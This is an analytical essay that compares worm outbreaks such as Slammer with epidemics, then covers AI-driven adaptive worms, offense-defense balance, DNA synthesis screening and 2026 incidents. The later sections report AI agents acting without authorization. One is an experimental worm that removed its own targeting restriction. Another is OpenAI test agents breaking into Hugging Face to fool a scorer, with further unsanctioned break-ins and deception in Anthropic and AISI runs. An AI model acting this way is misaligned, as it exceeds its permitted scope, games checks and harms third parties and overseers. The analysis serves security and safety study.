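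*The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) compares this equation with measurements of Slammer, a worm that infected computers running Microsoft database software on 25 January 2003. Epidemiologists use the equation to model a disease in a population where everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else. That assumption fits a worm that picks internet addresses at random better than it fits people, who mostly meet the same family and colleagues.

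For a worm like Slammer, b is the number of addresses each copy tries per second, multiplied by the share of addresses with a vulnerable machine. Early on, each copy tried about 4,000 addresses a second. If 75,000 of the internet's 4.3 billion possible addresses were vulnerable, each copy would infect another machine about every 14 seconds, and infections would double about every 10 seconds. Moore and colleagues measured a doubling time of 8.5 seconds, plus or minus one second, during the first minute. The calculated time would be closer to the measured one if more than 75,000 machines were vulnerable, which they thought quite possible.

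### Slammer and a respiratory virus

A worm that doubles every 8.5 seconds goes from one host to 75,000 in 2 minutes and 18 seconds, after a little over 16 doublings. A respiratory virus that doubled every three days, roughly as Covid-19 did in some countries before restrictions, would take about seven weeks to spread from one person to 75,000, which is about 30,000 times as long.

These times assume that nothing slows the doubling. If the 75,000 hosts are the whole susceptible population, the equation gives only half of them infected by then. Reaching 90% takes about three more doubling times, which is 27 seconds for the worm and nine or ten days for the virus. Population size has little effect on the timing. Infecting eight billion people, over 100,000 times as many, would take the virus 33 doublings instead of 16, or about 14 weeks.

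Slammer infected 90% of the vulnerable machines within ten minutes, though in theory it should have taken under three. Each copy sent out infection attempts as fast as its internet connection allowed, without waiting for answers, so the copies soon filled the networks and competed for bandwidth. After about three minutes, the worm was making 55 million attempts a second worldwide. That averages about 730 a second for each of 75,000 machines, less than a fifth of the early average. Some networks also failed under the load.

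The congestion also caused most of the disruption, as infected machines flooded their own sites' connections (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, *Inside the Slammer Worm*, 2003). The disrupted systems included emergency-call terminals in Bellevue, Washington, and some of Bank of America's cash machines.

Moore and colleagues also estimate that each copy infected seven machines a minute, and they treat this as equivalent to doubling every 8.5 seconds. That holds only if every copy infects exactly one machine every 8.5 seconds, all in step. In the equation above, seven infections a minute would mean doubling every six seconds, while doubling every 8.5 seconds corresponds to about five infections a minute, so one of the published figures needs correcting. The researchers saw 74,856 infected addresses, which is a minimum because a programming error in the worm hid others from them. Both problems are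 small compared with a factor of 30,000.

A worm's speed is also a poor predictor of how many machines it will infect. The Code Red worm of July 2001 took 37 minutes to double its infections but reached more than 359,000 machines, nearly five times as many as Slammer.

### What patching and vaccination do

The equation so far has no recovery. If infected hosts recover, or their owners clean them, at a rate g, and can then catch the infection again, it becomes

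di/dt = b·i·(1 − i) − g·i

The reproduction number, R, is the average number of new infections that one infected host causes when nearly all other hosts are susceptible. In this model, R = b/g. An outbreak grows if R is above 1 and dies out if R is below 1. Patching a computer and vaccinating a person both remove a susceptible host. If a share p of hosts is immune, R falls to (1 − p)·b/g. The outbreak can't grow once p exceeds 1 − 1/R, where R is the value before any hosts were immune.

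If people with the virus are infectious for five days on average, doubling every three days implies an R of about 2.2. A vaccine that fully protected 54% of people would then stop the spread, and one that fully protected 50% would lengthen the doubling time from three days to about 45.

Patching half of the vulnerable machines would have slowed Slammer but not stopped it. The doubling time would have risen from 8.5 to 17 seconds, and the worm would still have infected half of the remaining vulnerable machines in a little over four minutes. An infected computer kept sending out copies of the worm until somebody intervened. If that took an hour, each infected computer would have infected close to 300 others early in the outbreak (an R of about 300). Owners would then have had to patch 99.7% of the vulnerable machines to prevent an outbreak. A patch protects the computer that has it, but against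 a fast worm, patched computers give unpatched ones almost none of the indirect protection that vaccinated people give their neighbors.

Cleaning machines quickly enough would also have worked in principle, but the average infected machine would have had to go offline within about 12 seconds. Moore and colleagues concluded that defenses against such worms must be automatic. Many administrators began blocking Slammer's traffic within an hour. This relieved the congestion but did not limit the number of infections, because the worm had already reached almost every vulnerable machine.

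### Where worms and pathogens differ

| Feature | Computer worm | Transmissible pathogen |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Doubles in seconds to hours | Doubles in days or longer |
| Susceptible hosts | Machines with a particular flaw | Possibly most of humanity, if the pathogen is new |
| Variety among hosts | Different software usually stops the worm completely | People differ in immunity, but seldom enough to stop a new virus |
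| Mutation | Copies are normally identical; people write new versions | Copying errors constantly produce variants |
| Distribution of the cure | A patch costs almost nothing to copy, but owners have to install it | Every dose needs manufacture, transport and someone to give it |
| Reinfection | Likely if the owner cleans the machine but leaves the flaw | Depends on how long immunity lasts and how the pathogen changes |
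| After the spread stops | Copies survive on neglected machines | The pathogen may circulate for decades |

A worm's only clear advantage over a pathogen is speed. Variety among computers is what limits worms most. In November 1988 a graduate student, Robert Morris, released one of the first worms to spread across the internet. It had several ways to break in but could run on only two families of computer, so other machines were safe without their owners doing anything.

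Rare software gives its users only limited protection against a fast worm. Before Slammer, security specialists thought a worm would have trouble spreading among fewer than about 20,000 vulnerable machines, because random attempts would so seldom find one. Moore and colleagues calculated that a worm as fast as Slammer could infect a population of that size in under an hour. Software variety therefore limits how many machines one worm can infect, but it doesn't make the users of any particular product safe.

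Worms don't mutate usefully on their own, but their programmers can improve them. The first version of Code Red, released on 13 July 2001, generated the same list of "random" addresses on every machine, so new copies mostly contacted addresses that others had already tried, and infections grew only linearly. A version released six days later, on 19 July, fixed the mistake and spread exponentially. A biological virus would have needed a chance mutation to make such a jump.

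Once developed, a patch can in theory reach computers faster than a vaccine can reach people, but delays in installing patches remove much of that advantage. Microsoft had released a patch for Slammer's flaw about six months before the worm appeared. A patch for the flaw that WannaCry and NotPetya used in 2017 had also been available for months. VanDevender (2003) reports in *Network worms* that many machines stayed unpatched long after Code Red, despite heavy publicity.

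Worm outbreaks can also end in ways that epidemics can't. The Morris worm copied itself repeatedly onto the same machines until they became very slow, which alerted their operators. Programmers at several universities analyzed the worm and circulated fixes, and the outbreak was largely over within days. Some sites received the fixes late because they had disconnected from the network to protect themselves.

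WannaCry had a kill switch. Before attacking, the program tried to contact an unregistered web address, and it stopped if it got an answer. A researcher activated the switch just by registering that address, without repairing any computers or closing the flaw. Another author could have left the switch out, and nothing comparable exists for a virus that has infected millions of people.

### What cannot be undone

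A loss is irreversible if no later spending can return the victim to their state before the attack. Wiping a computer is reversible if the owner has a usable backup, but death is irreversible, as is some of the lasting illness among survivors of an infection.

Slammer's damage was almost entirely reversible, but only because its author chose not to make it destroy data. Nicholas Weaver, one of the researchers who measured the worm, told the San Diego Supercomputer Center that a slightly larger version could have erased the hard drives of infected machines. That version would have destroyed data on at least 75,000 computers before anybody could react, and owners could have recovered only what they had backed up.

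At the $12 million per death used earlier, a disease that kills 1% of the people it infects causes an average loss of $120,000 per infection, not counting medical costs or missed work. To match it, a worm would have to do $120,000 of damage to the average infected machine. Restoring an office computer from a backup costs far less. Damage to a server on which a whole hospital or factory depends could cost more, and a hospital outage may also kill patients, but such servers are a small share of the machines a worm infects. A pathogen can do irreversible harm even when the people it infects have no special importance to others.

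An outbreak can also be hard to reverse because some infection persists. Blaster, another 2003 worm, infected at least 100,000 Windows machines. *The Blaster Worm* (2005) reported that it was still around two years later, despite a removal tool from Microsoft and a second worm written to remove it. Moore and colleagues described a worse possibility, in which a worm stops spreading once it has infected everything it can and lies dormant on the machines until its author wants to use them. Many owners might never learn that their computers were infected.

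An old worm gradually loses targets as people eventually replace their computers with new ones that don't have the flaw it exploits. Pathogens, by contrast, keep gaining susceptible hosts, because millions of children are born without immunity every year and the immunity of older people may fade. Descendants of the 1918 influenza virus still circulate. Vaccination has eradicated only one human disease, smallpox, and that took almost two centuries from the first vaccine.

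### Worms that adapt to each machine

Variety among machines limits a worm's spread mostly because the worm can exploit only a fixed list of flaws. AI could remove that limit. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, a preprint still under peer review, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) tested a worm that uses an open-weight model to work out a separate attack for each machine it targets. They ran it 15 times, for seven days each, on an isolated network of 33 machines that included Linux and Windows computers and smaller connected devices. On average, it copied itself to 20.4 machines, or 62%.

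The worm also gained extensive control of an average of 23.1 of the network's 33 machines, or 70%. The preprint gives this as 73.8% of the network, a figure that TechTarget's *Researchers build autonomous AI worm that can reason and adapt* repeats. That percentage seems to come from dividing by the 31.3 flaws the worm identified in an average run instead of the 33 machines.

A worm that can adapt by exploiting different flaws can infect more machines than one that relies on a single flaw, and is harder to stop by patching. Suppose a machine can have any of five known flaws, and owners have patched each flaw on 90% of machines, independently of the others. A worm that relies on one flaw can infect 10% of the machines, while one that can use all five can infect 41%. If everyone then patched one of the flaws, a worm that relied on it could no longer spread, but the adaptive worm could still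 infect 34% of machines.

Reinfection becomes more likely for the same reason. Engadget's *Researchers show how AI-powered worms could wreak havoc on the internet* reports that the worm can reinfect a repaired computer through a different flaw. During the tests it used three flaws that became public only after its model's training had ended, so its list of attacks can grow without a new version from its author. Help Net Security's *Autonomous AI-driven worm can reason its way through corporate networks* (2026) reports that the worm once removed a restriction in its own code on which addresses it could attack, without being told to. In this respect it is more like an evolving virus than like Slammer, except that it searches for changes that work rather than relying on random copying errors.

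The adaptive worm is also nearly as slow as a disease. Punto Informatico's *Ricercatori creano un worm AI che infetta tutti i dispositivi* reports that the worm took five days to infect half of the test devices, because the model has to do a lot of work on each target. If the growth followed the spread equation, infections doubled about once a day. That is three times as fast as the virus in the example and about 10,000 times slower than Slammer.

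This gives defenders much more time than they had against Slammer. At one doubling a day, spread would stop if owners cleaned infected machines within about a day and a half on average, compared with 12 seconds for Slammer. But owners would also have to close the other flaws. If they took three days and left those open, R would be about 2, and roughly half of the susceptible machines would be infected at any time, however long owners kept cleaning. Better models and faster hardware would also shorten the doubling time. An extrapolation from 33 machines is very rough, but building a worm that both adapted to its targets and spread in minutes would take a much larger improvement than doubling the current speed.

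The 62% comes from test machines in which the researchers had put known weaknesses, so it is not an estimate for real networks. The worm could not find new flaws by itself. Only 44% of its individual attempts succeeded, and it did as well as it did because many copies kept trying. Trevor Horwitz, security chief at TrustNet, told TechTarget that real company networks are "messy", with old systems, inconsistent settings and security tools that make spreading harder. He expects attackers to use AI for parts of an attack, such as choosing exploits, before they use anything like this worm.

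Horwitz is probably right about the order, though messy networks also help attackers because unpatched flaws survive in old systems and inconsistent settings. The researchers deliberately left out features that would hide the worm, which a criminal would want to add. The experiment shows that variety among machines can fail to stop a worm from spreading when those machines have known weaknesses, but how often it would fail outside a laboratory is still unknown.

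### Amodei's warning about infected devices

In September 2026, Amodei warned that misaligned agents might take over the internet within six to twelve months. His warning assumes that variety among computer systems could fail to stop them almost everywhere. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic CEO just issued his biggest AI warning yet* quotes him writing of "the entire internet" and a "persistent botnet", a lasting network of infected machines under common control. He was extrapolating from July, when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. He accepted that the break-in did minimal economic damage, but thought that a more capable swarm with similar aims could have been catastrophic. Such a swarm would face the same obstacles to spreading as human attackers.

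Several security specialists told Axios that those obstacles are too large (Sabin, 2026, *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*). Numa Dhamani of iVerify called a takeover of the whole internet nearly impossible and expensive, because the internet is many separate networks and technologies. She also asked what "take over" would mean in practice. Greg Notch of Expel called the idea of a malicious swarm "far-fetched" and complained that such predictions skip the steps from concept to reality. Amodei gave few specifics, and the agents in the July incident had been running with their safety classifiers switched off.

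Dhamani's objection is strong against the words "entire internet" but weaker against the hundreds of billions of dollars in damage that Amodei also mentioned, because an attack could cost that much without affecting most computers. Rahul Madduluri of Doppel told Sabin that agents would only need to compromise a few widely used software providers to have a worldwide effect. CrowdStrike's faulty update had such an effect by accident. In terms of the equation, an attacker who can't infect many different kinds of machine can look for a large population of identical ones.

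Researchers at the security firm Calif have already used AI models to help build a worm for the Chinese messaging service WeChat, Sabin reports. The worm could take over an account and spread to the owner's contacts without anyone clicking on anything. Such a worm would not have to adapt to each user, because users of the same app run much the same software.

Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, raised a different obstacle. AI agents need a model and a lot of computing power, whereas an ordinary botnet costs its owner little to run. The company providing the model can cut the agents off, and an attacker who uses an open-weight model has to pay for the computing. Lee called this "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet". The Toronto experiment weakens his argument, since that worm ran an open-weight model on its victims' computers. But only some machines are powerful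 enough for that, and the strongest models need far more computing power than the one in the test. The most capable agents, which Amodei had in mind, are therefore more constrained.

In November 2026, outages hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the US Federal Aviation Administration, and the homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, passed on a suggestion that superintelligent AI might be responsible. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports that the causes were a network-capacity problem, a software bug and a router installation. The outages therefore don't support Amodei's prediction of a takeover, but it was also too early to count the absence of one against it, because the period he named runs from March to September 2027.

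## Whether AI helps defenders as much as attackers

A worm can exploit only unpatched flaws, so the danger from AI hacking depends on whether defenders fix flaws as fast as attackers find them. Security scholars call the relative ease of attacking and defending the offense-defense balance. AI could shift this balance toward either side, and perhaps in different directions for software and disease.

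Defenders in both fields go through the same four steps.

| Step | Software flaw | Outbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Search the code, ideally before anyone attacks | Notice unusual illness or find the pathogen in a sample, usually after people have caught it |
| Devise a fix | Rewrite the faulty code | Develop a vaccine or treatment |
| Distribute it | Send out an update, which owners install | Manufacture doses and give them to people |
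| Confirm that it worked | Repeat the attack on the repaired software | Run clinical trials and track infections |

AI models can already do much of the work of detecting threats and devising defenses for software, and a computer can repeat an attack within minutes. In biology, they also help mainly with those two steps, but manufacturing, trials and vaccination take most of the time.

### One model on both sides

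An attacker and a defender look for software flaws in the same way. The attacker then writes code to exploit a flaw, while the software's maker repairs it. Once users install the repair, attackers can no longer use the flaw against them. Biology has no close equivalent, because a scientist who discovers how a virus could become deadlier can't remove that possibility from the virus.

Mozilla, which makes Firefox, was among the defenders that got early access to Anthropic's strongest model in 2026. Schneier (2026), in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, quotes the company's account. Work with Claude Opus 4.6 led to fixes for 22 security-sensitive bugs in Firefox 148. Mozilla then searched with an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, and in April it released Firefox 150, which fixed 271 vulnerabilities found in that search. Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer,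 wrote that "Defenders finally have a chance to win, decisively", according to TechRepublic's *Mozilla Fixes 271 Firefox Bugs Using Anthropic’s Mythos AI* (2026).

The older model found less than 8% of the 293 flaws in the two counts. A company that had stopped after the first search would have remained exposed to anyone with the newer model. This is a strong argument for giving defenders the best model first. The comparison is rough, because Mozilla may have searched more of the code the second time. The counts also don't measure how much harm the flaws could have done, since an attacker often needs to combine several to take over a computer.

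Firefox is also close to a best case for defense. Mozilla controls the code, employs people who can judge a model's findings, and can update most copies of the browser automatically. Even so, the Firefox team warned that software developers probably face a rocky transition, though it doesn't expect AI to upend security in the long term (Newman, *Mozilla says its Firefox 150 release includes fixes for 271 vulnerabilities*).

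### When more searching favors the attacker

A simple model explains how the transition could be rocky and still end well for defenders. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, ask what happens when attackers and defenders both put more effort into finding flaws. Suppose a system has N flaws, the attacker finds A of them and the defender finds D, each at random. The attacker can expect to hold

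S = A × (N − D)/N

flaws that the defender doesn't know about. If there are 1,000 flaws and each side finds 100, the attacker has 90 that the defender missed. If each side finds 500, he has 250. If each finds 900, he is back to 90, and if each finds all 1,000, he has none.

More effort on both sides therefore helps the attacker until each has found half the flaws, and after that it helps the defender. At first the two sides mostly find different flaws, but as fewer remain undiscovered, the attacker finds few that the defender hasn't already repaired. Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in ground invasions, where a small defending army leaves gaps along a border and a large one can fill them.

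The model also shows the effect of early access. Suppose each side can find 100 flaws, and a new AI system multiplies that by five. If only defenders have the AI, they find 500 flaws, and the number attackers can use drops from 90 to 50. Once attackers get the AI too, that number rises to 250, but if defenders have kept searching and found 900 by then, it stays at 50. Early access is therefore valuable mainly for the work defenders complete before attackers get the same AI.

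Two of the model's assumptions probably bias its results in opposite directions. The first is that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated, but people who run the same AI system on the same code will tend to find the same flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe show that such overlap favors defenders. The second is that nobody introduces new flaws, but programmers add them all the time. To win decisively, defenders would have to find most flaws faster than new ones appear. Garfinkel and Dafoe conclude that the short-run effect of automated searching is ambiguous.

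Nobody knows how many flaws a large program contains, so it is hard to tell which half of the curve Firefox is on. If the 271 flaws were most of what remained, Holley's optimism is justified, but if tens of thousands remain, repairing those 271 hardly affects an attacker's chances. Garfinkel and Dafoe cite a similar, older argument by the security researcher Eric Rescorla, who thought attackers seldom rediscover the flaws that defenders find. In September, GPT-6 Astra still found several previously unknown flaws in a widely used browser.

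### From a finished patch to a repaired machine

In the model, a flaw stops being useful to attackers as soon as a defender finds it. In practice, attackers can still use it on any machine where the repair hasn't been installed. Suppose defenders have found 900 of the 1,000 flaws, but owners have installed repairs for only 60% of those. An attacker who finds 500 flaws can then use 230 of them against the average machine, instead of the 50 in the model.

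Hospitals and power companies have good reason to test a patch on their own equipment before relying on it, because an update can break the system it is meant to protect, as CrowdStrike's did in 2024. AI can write patches faster than people can test them, so a sudden increase in discovered flaws may create a backlog of untested patches. Models can also help with the testing, but an operator still has to schedule the downtime and take responsibility if something fails.

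Old equipment is harder to protect. The computers that control a pump or a medical scanner may run software that the manufacturer no longer supports, in which case nobody will supply a patch even if an AI model finds a flaw. The owner can disconnect the machine, put other defenses around it, or replace it, but replacement can take years of budgeting. Attackers only need to find the flaw, so better tools for finding flaws help them more than they help these owners.

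Small organizations often have a patch available but nobody to install it. Trump's June order and the "limited window" letter both call for government help for such organizations, but access to better models won't solve the problem if a utility's only technician has no time to fix several hundred flaws.

A patch can temporarily make people who are slow to install it less safe. Attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to work out which flaw the developer fixed, and AI makes that comparison faster. Large companies that update within days benefit from every published patch, but anyone who takes months is exposed to attackers who now know about the flaw.

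### How long the head start lasts

Developers give defenders a head start by restricting a new model to trusted users. The head start ends, at the latest, when somebody releases an equally capable open-weight model. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, estimates that recent open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by 4 to 7 months.

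The two ends of that range come from different tests. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as the strongest models from four months earlier. On The Last Ones, the simulated company network, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI gives less weight to the simulations because it has fewer of them. It also thinks it may have slightly underestimated the open-weight models, since it made no special effort to get their best performance.

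Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made their large jump in ability in April 2026. If the same lag applied, an open-weight model of similar strength would have appeared between August and November. AISI cautions that its estimate doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat that jump, and a later test suggests they may take longer. British and American government testers found that Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, was better at hacking than GLM-5.2 but far behind the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. K3 also helped the testers develop exploits without refusing.

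Mozilla can repair a browser in four to seven months, but many other software owners need longer. Victims of the Slammer worm had left Microsoft's patch uninstalled for about six months. Most organizations also get less than the full four to seven months, because they have to wait for a software maker with early access to publish a repair. Some attackers don't wait for open-weight models. The thieves who broke into Mexican government agencies used Claude, a closed model.

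Open-weight models help defenders as well. A hospital can run one on its own computers without sending any data to a developer, and nobody can withdraw it. They are also cheap. AISI puts the cost of a long simulated attack at about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, compared with $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model did not get as far. Low prices help a small utility check its own network, but the utility then has to act on what it finds, while a criminal can use the same low prices to attack many networks and ignore the ones where he fails.

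### An outbreak spreads while defenders organize

Amodei argues that defenders are at a structural disadvantage in biology because pathogens spread by themselves, while people have to organize detection, vaccination and treatment across whole populations. Unless they do this extremely quickly, which he says is rare, much of the damage happens before they can respond. He therefore has limited hopes for biological defense and expects to rely mainly on prevention until technology improves.

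If infections double every three days, a ten-day delay means about ten times as many infections. The response can also be much larger than the attack. After the anthrax letters of 2001, 32,000 people took preventive antibiotics and cleaning postal buildings cost more than $200 million, according to Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*. There were only 22 infections, or about one for every 1,450 people treated. Anthrax doesn't normally spread from person to person.

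AI could make detection faster. The startup Radical Numerics says its model can identify both natural and AI-engineered pathogens without an internet connection, according to a summary in Homeland Security News Wire's *A Startup Wants to Fight AI Bioweapons with AI*. That would be useful in a clinic or at an airport, but somebody still has to collect samples from the right people early enough.

Using AI to design vaccines faster would save little time if trials and manufacture still took months. Scientists designed one of the first Covid-19 vaccines within days of seeing the virus's genome in January 2020, using mRNA, a technology that lets them adapt a vaccine to a new virus quickly. Mass vaccination began that December. Even if AI had cut the design time to an hour, it would have saved only days. A model that predicted which vaccine would be safe and effective could save more time by shortening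 trials, if regulators trusted it.

Some early evidence suggests that AI can help with manufacture. OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory and tested more than 36,000 mixtures for producing a standard protein. Hindustan Times reports that the cost of the ingredients fell about 40%, from $698 to $422 per gram. People still had to keep the laboratory running, and making a test protein more cheaply is far from making millions of vaccine doses.

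Air cleaning is promising because it doesn't depend on anyone identifying the pathogen or designing a cure, so it can work from the first day. Amodei mentions one method, far-UVC, which is ultraviolet light that can kill airborne microbes and appears to be much safer for people than ordinary germ-killing lamps. To stop a virus whose infections double every three days, clean air and protective equipment would have to cut transmission by more than half, which would be hard because people also infect one another at home and at close range. AI may help researchers improve the lamps, but most of the work would be installing them in many buildings.

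### Screening DNA orders

Defenders have a better chance before an outbreak begins. Laboratories often order synthetic DNA from commercial suppliers, who can compare the sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins and check that the customer has a legitimate use for it.

These checks have been weak. Researchers at MIT tested 38 suppliers, and 36 of them filled an order. Each supplier shipped only fragments and had no way to know what the others were sending, but together the fragments were enough to make the 1918 influenza virus. Amodei's description of the orders as containing the virus's sequence makes the failure sound simpler than it was. According to the University of Nebraska Medical Center, the researchers had also lightly disguised the orders, and the result applies to screening as companies practised it in October 2023. A buyer would still have had to assemble the fragments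 and produce a working virus, and most novices failed at this kind of work in the 2025 laboratory trial.

DNA suppliers can update their screening software much as other companies patch theirs. In October 2025, a study in *Science* reported that some protein sequences redesigned by AI could get past the software. The researchers had not shown that the proteins would be dangerous, and screening companies distributed fixes before the paper appeared, Hindustan Times reports. Biological defense can therefore be quick when it consists of software, but a fix helps only if suppliers use the software.

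On 3 June 2026, researchers, AI executives and former White House officials published an open letter asking for mandatory screening and recordkeeping for nucleic acid synthesis, which GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) reprinted. The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), which helped organize the letter, wrote in *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) that the signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, Nobel laureates, and leaders of American companies that make synthetic DNA. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) noted in Fortune that the AI executives were asking Congress for protection against a threat their own technology had helped create.

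The letter asks for records because they can reveal when orders that look harmless individually are dangerous together. DNA makers and AI companies also have commercial reasons to support the proposal. DNA makers that already screen would no longer lose business to competitors that don't, and AI companies would share the burden of prevention with another industry. These interests don't make the proposal wrong. Amodei says screening should add to the safeguards on AI models, not replace them.

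Five months later, on 5 November, the White House acted on part of this request by issuing a national screening policy, which NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes. People and institutions that receive federal money for life sciences research will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the letters of the genetic code), verify their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. Violators can lose their funding immediately and be ineligible for up to five years.

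The policy also applies to benchtop synthesizers, machines that print DNA inside a laboratory. New ones may run only jobs that an approved screening system has authorized, with limited exceptions for offline use. The rules take effect in stages and apply in full from October 2027, so most of this protection was not yet in place in December 2026.

Even then, the policy won't cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals, and a supplier that sells only to them will have little reason to pay for screening. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of Science's reporting, gives the views of three American researchers. Drew Endy of Stanford called the change from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which has to run the system, would get enough money. Kevin Esvelt of MIT worried that terrorists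 could get around the length limit by splitting orders among suppliers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that the policy leaves older benchtop machines in use, and that a pathogen can be altered without ordering new DNA.

NTI wants Congress to extend the rules to every supplier. Two bipartisan bills, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, were still pending in mid-November. NTI hoped for a combined law early in the Congress that begins in January 2027. The Scientist's *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* describes a California bill with similar aims, AB 1864, but argues for a single federal standard because buyers could easily get around differing state rules.

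Buyers can also order from foreign suppliers. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, discusses parallel efforts in the United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand. She thinks American rules could spread without a treaty, because foreign suppliers would have to follow them to sell in the American market. That is plausible for large exporters but less so for a small company with only local customers.

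An attacker needs to find only one careless DNA supplier. IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* concludes that two decades of voluntary measures have not closed this route. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets goals for 2030 of having more than 80% of companies screen both orders and customers, and 90% of providers recognize dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If 80% of suppliers screened and 90% of those caught a given order, 28% of all suppliers would still ship it. The plan therefore also aims to keep attackers from learning which suppliers those are. An attacker choosing at random would have a 72% chance that the first supplier caught the order and possibly reported it.

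### A dangerous transition

*The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes* (Tabarrok, 2023) argues against predictions that AI will favor attackers, on the grounds that new technology tends to help attackers and defenders about equally. Part of its evidence is that deaths in conflict show no clear long-run trend, even though weapons have improved for centuries. The reply *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”* objects that deaths in conflict don't measure the balance. They also depend on how often people fight, and Garfinkel and Dafoe note that some scholars think an advantage for attackers can make leaders more cautious. Death rates could therefore stay steady even if attacking became much easier or harder.

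Tabarrok's claim could also be right about the long run even if the risk is high over the next few years. Suppose the chance of a catastrophic cyberattack is 5% a year for three years, while attackers exploit flaws that owners haven't repaired, and 0.2% a year after that. The chance of at least one such attack is then 14% in the first three years and 4% in the following twenty. Defenders would eventually have a lasting advantage, but most of the risk would come in the first three years, which matter most for judging which catastrophe comes first.

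The long-run case for defenders is also stronger in software than in biology. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, defenders eventually win because a program has a finite number of flaws, and its maker can repair them or replace the program. Scientists can't make a vaccine in advance for every pathogen somebody might design, and AI may increase the number of possible designs faster than the number of vaccines. Air cleaning and protective equipment work against many pathogens at once, so they could give defenders a similar advantage in biology, but only after governments and building owners had spent years buying and installing them.

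## Hacking as a stand-in for worry about autonomous agents

Much of what officials and journalists called cyber risk in 2026 was not deliberate misuse, so anyone comparing cyberattack with biological misuse needs to ask whether a person or an AI agent chose the target. Defenders seldom need to ask this, because a patch keeps out the intruder in either case.

### Three worries under one name

Someone who talks about AI and cyber risk may mean that criminals, terrorists or governments will use AI to attack, or that AI agents will attack without anyone telling them to. Or the person may treat hacking skill as a sign that a model could act independently, including in fields unrelated to computer security.

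A cyberattack is misuse only when a person uses AI to carry it out, so only those attacks are directly comparable to someone using AI to make a pathogen. An attack that an AI agent launches unprompted is a loss of control. An AI's hacking skill can make either danger worse.

Whether an AI-enabled attack is misuse depends on who decided to attack, not on how much of the work the AI did. In December 2025, two US senators wrote to the national cyber director about the Chinese espionage campaign in which Claude had done most of the work. They warned of foreign adversaries "deploying autonomous AI systems", according to MeriTalk's *Senators Sound Alarm After First AI-Driven Cyberattack Hits 30 Targets*. Testimony that the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published for a hearing in June describes a suspected Chinese group that deployed an agent against Asian technology firms and let it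 choose its own tools. Both are cases of misuse, because people chose to attack and picked the victims.

The distinction also affects how to estimate the risk. Most human attackers have reasons to stop short of a catastrophe, such as wanting a ransom or fearing retaliation. Those reasons don't restrain an agent that is trying to finish a task. But an agent's unprompted break-in at a company is not evidence of how many people want to cause a disaster.

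Even careful sources mix worries about hacking with worries about autonomous agents. Saeri and colleagues separate "weapons and cyberattacks" from "dangerous capabilities", but their description of dangerous capabilities also includes cyber offense, along with deception and self-proliferation (a system's ability to spread copies of itself). An expert worried about an AI-aided attack on a power grid could reasonably have counted it in both categories. The experts gave the two categories almost the same chance of catastrophe, and neither figure measures the risk from human hackers alone.

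The clause on human oversight in California's SB 53 makes the law's definition of a cyberattack fit an attack by a runaway agent better than one by a criminal.

### What agents did without authorization in 2026

Three sets of incidents caused most of the alarm that summer. All of them happened while people were testing how well models could hack.

| Where the agents were working | Scale | What they did | Known harm |
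|---|---|---|---|
| Tests at OpenAI, July | About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files; about 700 joined the attack | Broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets | Intruders ran code on dozens of servers and obtained limited private data |
| Tests of Anthropic's models, from April | 6 of 141,006 runs | Broke into three organizations | Theft of login details, access to several hundred rows of data, and malicious code on 15 systems |
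| Tests at AISI, 25 to 28 July | 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs | Tried to plant malicious code and to deceive real people | None found |

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on 8 July and meant to keep them isolated from one another. It asked each agent to exploit software flaws, but nobody asked them to attack Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) concluded that the agents mainly wanted to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. Many had impossible tasks. Their written reasoning showed that they recognized the attack as out of bounds, but they joined anyway.

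OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the attack did not improve the agents' scores, because the real scorer never made the check they were trying to get around. The test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another came from those 198.

This account of scale and motive is fairly well supported. The three investigators, from METR and the research group Redwood Research, worked at OpenAI for six days, read from over a thousand transcripts and took no payment. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they say that, apart from what they noted in the text, it removed nothing important to their conclusions.

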